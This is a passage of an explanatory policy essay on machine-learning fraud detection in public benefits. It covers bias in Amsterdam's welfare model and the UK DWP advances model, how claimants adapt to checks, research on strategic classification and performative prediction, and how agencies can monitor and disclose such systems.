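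The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to others among cases labeled worth investigating, and did the opposite among cases labeled fine. This almost removed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants.

The city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality, but the correction also widened the gap in the false discovery rate and the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often. Chouldechova's identity rules out equality on every measure, but better information about applicants could have reduced the errors for everyone, so Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in calling such tradeoffs mathematically guaranteed.

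#### What the pilot showed

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The model was now biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others and women 22 percent more often than men. It also failed to meet the city's other goals, as the number of investigations rose and the share of flagged applications that deserved investigation hardly changed.

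Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low, as might be expected when a model is trained on data where half the cases were suspicious. Raising the cutoff would have reduced investigations but might not have fixed the bias. Some of the reversal may have been chance, since three months of applications give few wrong flags per group. The correction was also fitted to past investigations, and new applicants may not have resembled the people investigated.

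The pilot's design was also flawed because the model replaced the caseworkers completely, which left the city with nothing to compare it with. If caseworkers had handled a random half of the applications, the city could have seen whether they made the same mistakes that summer.

The City of Amsterdam had promised in the Dutch algorithm register to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for citizens, and in November 2023 it decided to stop. The city handled this better than most, because it first tested the model without consequences, measured bias in the live pilot, and gave outsiders the code and results. Its experience also shows the risk of testing for bias only once, before launch.

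### The UK's Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't wait for the first payment can ask for an advance, and DWP uses a machine-learning model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. An employee then decides whether to approve each one.

DWP has some good safeguards. The employee reviewing a request doesn't see the model's score or know that the model chose the request. Staff also receive a random sample of requests the model rated low risk, so a referral isn't itself a sign of guilt. According to DWP, the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection would.

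The 2025 assessment compares groups using two ratios. The referral ratio compares how often the model flagged each group, and the correct-referral ratio compares precision, counting a referral as correct if the employee refused the advance. In the last column, I estimate how often the model wrongly referred each group, assuming that 20 percent of the comparison group's referrals were correct.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral | Wrong referral (estimate) |
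|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aged 16–24** | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| **Aged 45–54** | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| **Aged 55–65** | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| **Not UK nationals** | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| **Couples** | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| **Reported an illness** | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

DWP hasn't published the precision, but 20 percent is probably near the top of the plausible range. The department estimates that fraud and error in advances came to no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in 2024–25, or 7.5 percent. If fraud and error affect a similar share of requests, finding fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection would give a precision of at most about 22 percent.

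People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but referrals of the older group had only 0.23 times the precision. DWP advises caution because the older group made up 0.1 percent of the data. Since the model can't have referred more than 100 percent of the older group, the 49-fold ratio implies that it referred at most about 2 percent of those aged 35 to 44.

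#### DWP's fairness test

DWP treats a result as good when the ratios for referral rate and precision move in the same direction. The results for couples and for people who reported an illness passed because both groups had lower referral rates and lower precision. The result for claimants who weren't UK nationals failed because the model referred them more often without higher precision.

DWP's test is hard to defend because it can miss a problem under either of two fairness standards. If flags should be equally likely to be correct for every group, the correct-referral ratio should be close to 1 whatever the referral ratio is. Non-UK nationals meet that standard, but couples fail it badly because their referrals were only a quarter as likely to be correct. If honest people should face equal risks of being referred, couples pass, but only because the model referred fewer of them. Non-UK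 nationals have a serious complaint under this standard, since the model wrongly referred them about 2.3 times as often as UK nationals.

The department concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and then repeat the analysis. It argues that the disparities don't show that any group is more likely to commit fraud, because fraudsters lie about who they are. That is a fair point about blame, but an honest foreign claimant whose request resembles a fraudster's can still be wrongly flagged.

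#### Is the harm worth it?

The typical harm from a wrong referral seems small. Requests that the model referred and staff then approved had a median delay of one day, compared with none for requests that no fraud check had stopped. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and a claimant who needs an advance may have no money for food while waiting. It also leaves out honest people whose requests staff refused.

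The benefit is also small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, put the direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. If 20 percent of referrals were correct, 28,000 would be wrong, and the savings would be at most about £180 per wrong referral, which probably justifies a day's delay. If 5 percent were correct, 133,000 would be wrong, and the savings would be at most £38 per wrong referral, making the case for the delay much weaker.

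Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more fraud, but he also said the department has no formal random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. DWP must still have some estimate from its random sample, because it calculated that the model was 2.9 times as effective. Publishing that estimate would let outsiders work out the precision for each group.

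#### Scrutiny and new models

DWP published its assessment only after pressure. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, an earlier internal analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained that analysis under freedom of information rules. DWP said then that it had no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. In *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the charity credits a critical report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee with getting DWP to commit to publishing its analysis.

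Campaigners remain unconvinced. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model scores almost a million requests a year and that tests of other DWP pilot models also found disparities.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, reached a more favorable conclusion. In August 2026, after DWP showed it confidential data, the IMA announced in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* that it would take no further action. It was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model, and that DWP had effective safeguards.

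The assurance rules out one cause of the gap, but the gap still exists. Amsterdam's model didn't use nationality and the IRS doesn't know taxpayers' race, yet both systems treated groups very differently. Other information, such as how recently someone opened a bank account, can stand in for the missing characteristic. The published figures are therefore better evidence than the assurance of how the model affects foreign claimants.

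In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, and for the results by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That may be literally true, since the advances model refers requests to staff for a check before payment, but DWP didn't say who gets flagged.

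Public records are little help in finding out who is wrongly flagged. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*, in February 2026 only 11 entries in the UK government's register of algorithms mentioned fraud.

DWP is testing an AI model that would choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. The department says staff will make all the decisions. A review could harm an honest person far more than a day's wait would, especially if it interrupts payments, so DWP should publish the trial's precision and wrong referrals for each group before it extends the model.

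## What happens when claimants adapt?

Precision, sensitivity and savings all describe how claimants behaved during one period, but people react to new checks. They can react in four ways:

- **Deterrence.** Some people stop cheating.
- **Evasion.** Some keep cheating but change their claims so that the system doesn't flag them.
- **Displacement.** Some take the same fraud to another program, or to another way into the same program.
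- **Honest reactions.** Honest people change how they claim, or stop claiming money they are owed.

### Precision after each reaction

The table shows how each reaction would affect the insurer with a million claims, whose system flags 90 percent of fraudulent claims and 5 percent of honest ones.

| What happens | Frauds left | Frauds flagged | Precision | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing changes** | 5,000 | 4,500 | 8.3% | 500 |
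| **Half of the frauds stop** | 2,500 | 2,250 | 4.3% | 250 |
| **Half move to another insurer** | 2,500 | 2,250 | 4.3% | 250 |
| **Half learn to evade, and the system catches only 20% of those** | 5,000 | 2,750 | 5.2% | 2,250 |
| **Half of the wrongly flagged honest people stop claiming** | 5,000 | 4,500 | 15.3% | 500 |

Precision falls when the system deters fraud, because there are fewer fraudulent claims to flag. It falls slightly less when fraudsters learn to evade the system. It rises only when honest people give up on claiming, so an insurer that judged its system by precision would prefer the outcome that is worst for its customers.

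The number of flags is no better as a guide, because it falls by 4 percent if half of the fraudulent claimants stop committing fraud and by 3 percent if half learn to evade detection.

Random audits of unflagged claims can show whether fraudulent claimants have stopped or learned to evade detection. In 3,000 audits, the insurer would find about one missed fraud on average if half of them had stopped, and about seven if half had learned to evade.

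Audits at one insurer can't show whether new checks stopped fraud or moved it elsewhere, because the fraud disappears from that insurer's records either way. In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection*, Miller says that investigators described criminal networks turning to call centers after their online applications failed. To measure displacement, an agency has to audit random claims in the places where the fraud might have gone, before and after the new checks start. If the checks reduce fraud by 2,500 claims in one program but move 2,000 of those to neighboring programs, they have prevented only 500.

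Shi's study of Medicare audits found a large deterrent effect, but many published deterrence figures are projections. GAO reports an IRS estimate that sustained spending on audits of certain taxpayers could bring in an extra $38.8 billion over fiscal years 2024 to 2034, because people become more careful after an audit. The IRS based that estimate on academic research and its own historical data, so it depends on future taxpayers reacting as past ones did.

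### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models evasion as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can then change his information before Jury applies it, but changing it takes money or effort. He wants to be accepted without using too much of either. Jury wants to judge him by what he was like before the change.

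For example, a school might notice that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill their homes with books that nobody reads.

In a hypothetical example, an agency pays home care companies without a review if enough of their visits have complete notes. In past data, every honest company had complete notes for at least 60 percent of its visits and every dishonest one had them for 59 percent or less, so a cutoff of 60 percent separates the two groups perfectly. But each extra percentage point costs a company $2, whether the notes are real or made up, and avoiding a review is worth $50, so a company will raise its percentage by up to 24 points if it needs to. Once the agency publishes the cutoff, every dishonest company that starts at 36 percent or more can pass.

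The agency can respond by raising the cutoff to 84. A dishonest company at 59 percent would need 25 more points, which would cost the whole $50, so it doesn't try. An honest company at 60 percent pays $48 for the 24 points it needs. The rule separates the companies perfectly again, but honest companies that used to pass for free now pay up to $48 each.

For these simple costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a rule that is almost as good as possible. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to finding a rule that merely can't be improved by small changes. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged the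 spammers' costs and there was only a little gaming.

But the rule works only if dishonest companies' costs are high enough. If a company can invent notes for 50 cents a point, it can reach any cutoff up to 100 percent for about $20. AI may be lowering these costs. Miller warns that it will let fraudsters produce convincing false documents and complete applications in bulk, though she gives no figures for how much fraud already uses it. An agency that expects this should rely less on documents that claimants supply and more on records that others hold, such as payroll data. Those records contain errors too, as HMRC found with its travel data.

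The game also has no punishment for lying; Contestant pays only to change his information. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) calls audit risk the lever that this theory lacks. In the home-care example, suppose the agency audits a random 10 percent of the companies it clears and fines them $200 for invented notes. The expected fine for a company that cheats is $20, so cheating is worth only $30. Dishonest companies will now add at most 14 points, and the agency can lower the cutoff from 84 to 74. Honest companies then pay at most $28 instead of $48. This works only if auditors can tell invented notes from real ones.

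### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers the broader problem of predictions that change the outcomes they predict, with strategic classification as a special case. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Engineers usually score a model on a fixed set of data. Here, each model θ produces its own data, D(θ), because people react to it. Perdomo and colleagues therefore define a model's performative risk as its average error on the data it produces:

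performative risk of θ = average of loss(z; θ), for cases z drawn from D(θ)

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on the latest cases. Suppose 8 percent of claims for some service would be fraudulent if nobody checked them. The agency checks more claims when it predicts more fraud, and each percentage point of predicted fraud leads to enough checks to cut actual fraud by 0.6 points:

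actual fraud = 8 − 0.6 × predicted fraud

In the first year the agency predicts a fraud rate of 8 percent, checks many claims and finds that the rate has fallen to 3.2 percent. It retrains its model, predicts 3.2 percent and checks fewer claims, so fraud rises to 6.1 percent. The rate is 4.4 percent the next year and 5.4 percent the year after, and it eventually settles at 5 percent. The prediction is now correct, and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

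If each predicted point cut fraud by a full point instead of 0.6, the rate would alternate between 8 and 0 percent forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. If either condition fails, it may never settle.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. If the agency in the example kept checking as though the rate were 8 percent, fraud would stay at 3.2 percent, even though its prediction would be wrong every year. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in such cases. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's probabilities can match the outcomes it helped cause even when its performative risk is as high as possible. An agency should therefore decide how much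 to check by comparing the benefits and harms of checking, even if its forecasts then look too high.

According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction assumes that people's reactions change smoothly with the model, whereas the other approaches in the survey model what each person wants. An agency using performative prediction doesn't need to know fraudsters' costs, but it still has to estimate how strongly they react.

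### The Kenya experiment

The best evidence that a score can withstand manipulation comes from Nairobi. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tested scores like those that digital lenders in Kenya calculate from applicants' phone use. Gaming is a problem for these lenders. One swindler studied a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

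Björkegren and colleagues installed an app on the phones of 1,557 adults. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls, but not the content of calls or messages. Each week, the app offered participants a payment, usually with conditions attached. The experiment had three parts:

1. In control weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones. This showed their normal behavior.
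2. In other weeks, the app paid a random amount for one type of behavior, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. This showed how easily people could change it.
3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it "guessed" that the participant was, for example, a high earner. Behind each guess was a formula based on up to three types of behavior.

In the last part, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two types of formula. The standard type used the behaviors that had predicted income, or another characteristic, in the control weeks. The manipulation-robust type also took into account how easily people could change each behavior. Some participants saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different behavior, while the others knew only which characteristic the app was predicting.

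The researchers modeled the change in a behavior as the payment for it divided by how hard the behavior is to change. They estimated that paying one cent per action would lead people to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls, and would hardly affect the average length of their calls. In the formula for income, the robust method therefore reduced the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters and the weight on calls made by only an eighth.

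The next table gives the typical difference (root mean squared error) between what people received under the formulas and what the researchers would have paid them based on each person's true characteristics. The figures are averages over all the characteristics.

| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard formula** | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| **Robust formula** | $3.71 | $4.13 |

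Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23 percent. When the robust formula was disclosed, its error was about 9 percent higher than the standard formula's error when kept secret.

The evidence that robust formulas do better under disclosure is stronger than the evidence that disclosure does harm. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only people they had never paid to change any of the behaviors in the formula, the disclosed robust formula still had a lower error than the disclosed standard one ($4.11 against $4.68). But the standard formula's error was higher when it was secret ($5.12) than when it was disclosed, though the figure for the secret formula is imprecise.

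All the formulas predicted poorly. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the differences in income, and the errors were about as large as the average payment. Participants also had no reason to fear punishment, since the researchers had invited them to change their behavior.

An agency can't pay fraudsters to show how easily they can fake a record, so it can't copy the whole method, but experienced investigators could estimate this instead. The researchers also asked people hypothetical questions about how much they would change their behavior and built a formula for income from the answers. They predicted that this formula would have an error of $3.64 after disclosure, compared with $3.59 for the robust formula and $3.88 for the standard one.

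The same research simulates an agency that simply keeps retraining its formula. The standard formula had an error score of 0.25 on its training data but 4,198 once people reacted to it. After one round of retraining, the scores were 1.90 and 1,491, and after two rounds they were 0.25 and 4,215. The formula was still alternating between these two patterns after 1,000 rounds. The robust formula scored 7.27 on its training data and 6.86 in use. The researchers chose the simulation's settings to make manipulation matter a lot, so the size of the gap means little. But the example shows that a model can fit its training data well every year and still fail in use.

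### Honest people who stop claiming

Some economists argue that a hassle can help a program, because only people who really need the money will put up with it. The evidence on who gives up is mixed. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied 30,000 older people who probably qualified for food assistance (SNAP) but weren't receiving it. Over nine months, 6 percent of those who weren't contacted enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who received a letter saying they probably qualified and 18 percent of those who were also offered help with the application. The additional enrollees were healthier and had higher incomes than people who enrolled without any contact, so the paperwork had mostly kept out people in less need.

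Deshpande and Li found in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) that after the Social Security Administration closed some of its field offices, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16 percent, while applications fell by only 10 percent. The closures had therefore disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified. The effect was largest for people with little education.

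Neither study was about fraud flags, but a flag adds the same kinds of burden, such as forms, deadlines and unanswered calls. Fraudsters may mind these burdens less than honest people do, because someone who files hundreds of false claims can spread the effort of learning the procedure across all of them rather than just one.

A program can mistake these losses for savings. If 5 percent of the insurer's 49,750 wrongly flagged customers each give up a valid $2,000 claim, spending falls by about $5 million, which would be counted as savings from the system in a before-and-after comparison. In the threshold rule, a 5 percent chance of losing a $2,000 claim adds $100 to the harm of a wrong flag, raising it from $150 to $250. The probability of fraud needed to justify a payment hold then rises from 11.6 to 15.6 percent.

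To measure how many honest people its flags drive away, an agency can track whether people cleared by its reviewers claim again. If 85 percent of honest people just above the system's cutoff claim again the next year, compared with 92 percent of those just below it, the flag probably drove away 7 percent of the first group. Reviewers also have to check a random sample of the people just below the cutoff to establish which of them are honest.

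### Testing a system over time

Developers often split their data at random, training a model on one part and testing it on the other. If a fraud ring sent in 40 similar claims, some will be in each part, and the model will recognize the ones in the test. A fairer test uses claims filed after those in the training data. A model trained on claims from 2023 and 2024 might catch 90 percent of the frauds in a random test from those years, but only 70 percent of those from 2025. The agency should expect something closer to 70 percent.

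The later claims used for testing have to be old enough that investigators have finished reviewing them. If confirming a fraud takes a year, many of last month's frauds will still be labeled honest, and the model's correct flags on them will count as false positives.

Even a test on later data can't show how claimants will react to a new system, because they sent those claims before it existed. Only monitoring the system in use can show that. GAO advises agencies to decide in advance how much drift, or change in the data or the model's results, they will accept before someone has to act. In the insurer's example, an alarm set to go off when the number of flags changed by 10 percent would not have gone off while half of the fraudsters learned to evade the system. The agency should therefore also track how many frauds its random audits find among unflagged claims.

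Fraud may fall because the economy improved or because the system deterred people. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) covers how to detect data drift caused by a model's own predictions. An agency can check for this more directly with a random holdout of clinics. If fraud falls as much in the holdout, the cause probably lies outside the system, unless the holdout clinics also expected the new checks.

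According to GAO, the IRS reviews its identity theft filters and changes or retires those with many false positives. This makes sense for a filter that never worked, but a filter that deterred every thief would produce only false positives, and the thieves could return once the IRS retired it. Before retiring a filter that used to catch a lot of fraud, an agency could switch it off for a random tenth of cases and audit a sample of those cases over the following year.

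Monitoring can also reveal weaknesses outside the model. Analysts at the Social Security Administration noticed suspicious transactions after changes to people's direct deposit details. The agency found that some of its controls weren't stopping fraudsters from redirecting payments, and it updated its procedures.

### Covert test claims

GAO also suggests that managers secretly test their own controls. For example, they can submit invented invoices that contain errors or exceed a limit and see whether the agency flags, rejects or pays them. Unlike the planted files used to test a language model, these invoices go through the whole process, including review by staff. If the system flags 54 of 60 false invoices, its sensitivity is 90 percent, but if reviewers then clear 18 of the 54, the agency stops only 36, or 60 percent.

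Covert tests are especially useful for spotting evasion. If the system flags 54 of 60 test claims one year and 42 of 60 similar ones the next, the fall from 90 to 70 percent is probably too large to be due to chance, and the agency would learn of it long before a court ruled on a real case. The agency should repeat some types of test claim every year so that the results are comparable, and base others on schemes that investigators recently uncovered. It also has to keep the test claims out of the training data and cancel any payments on them. As with planted files, a good result applies only to the kinds of fraud the testers thought of.

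### How much should an agency publish?

Publishing an agency's criteria helps honest people follow them and challenge mistakes, but it also helps dishonest people get around them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early version of the Kenya paper, cites research on two cases. After local officials in Colombia learned exactly how a program determined eligibility, manipulation of the program reached an amount equal to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, in order to look poorer.

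Secrecy offers some protection. In the Kenya experiment, 39 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the formula rewarded when it was secret, compared with 75 percent when the researchers disclosed it. But each challenge in the experiment lasted only about a week, while a professional fraudster can keep trying for months. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a rule can leak and that outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. Miller wants agencies to review how much their denial letters reveal about what triggered a flag, though she accepts that people have a right to an explanation. An honest person can't correct a wrong record without knowing which one it is, so an agency should name the record even if it doesn't reveal how much weight the record carried.

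It makes sense to decide separately for each kind of information:

| Information | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **What a valid claim needs** | Yes | People who meet the requirements are complying, not evading |
| **Which sources of data the system uses** | Usually | People can correct errors in their records |
| **Error rates, overall and by group** | Yes | They give a fraudster almost no help |
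| **Exact cutoffs and weights** | Usually not | They show how far a claim can go without a flag |
| **The share of claims audited at random** | Yes | Nobody can avoid a random audit by changing a claim |

The agency can still let independent testers examine the cutoffs and weights in confidence, as DWP did when it showed the IMA its data on Universal Credit. But the public then has to trust a conclusion it can't check, so the agency should publish the error rates as well.
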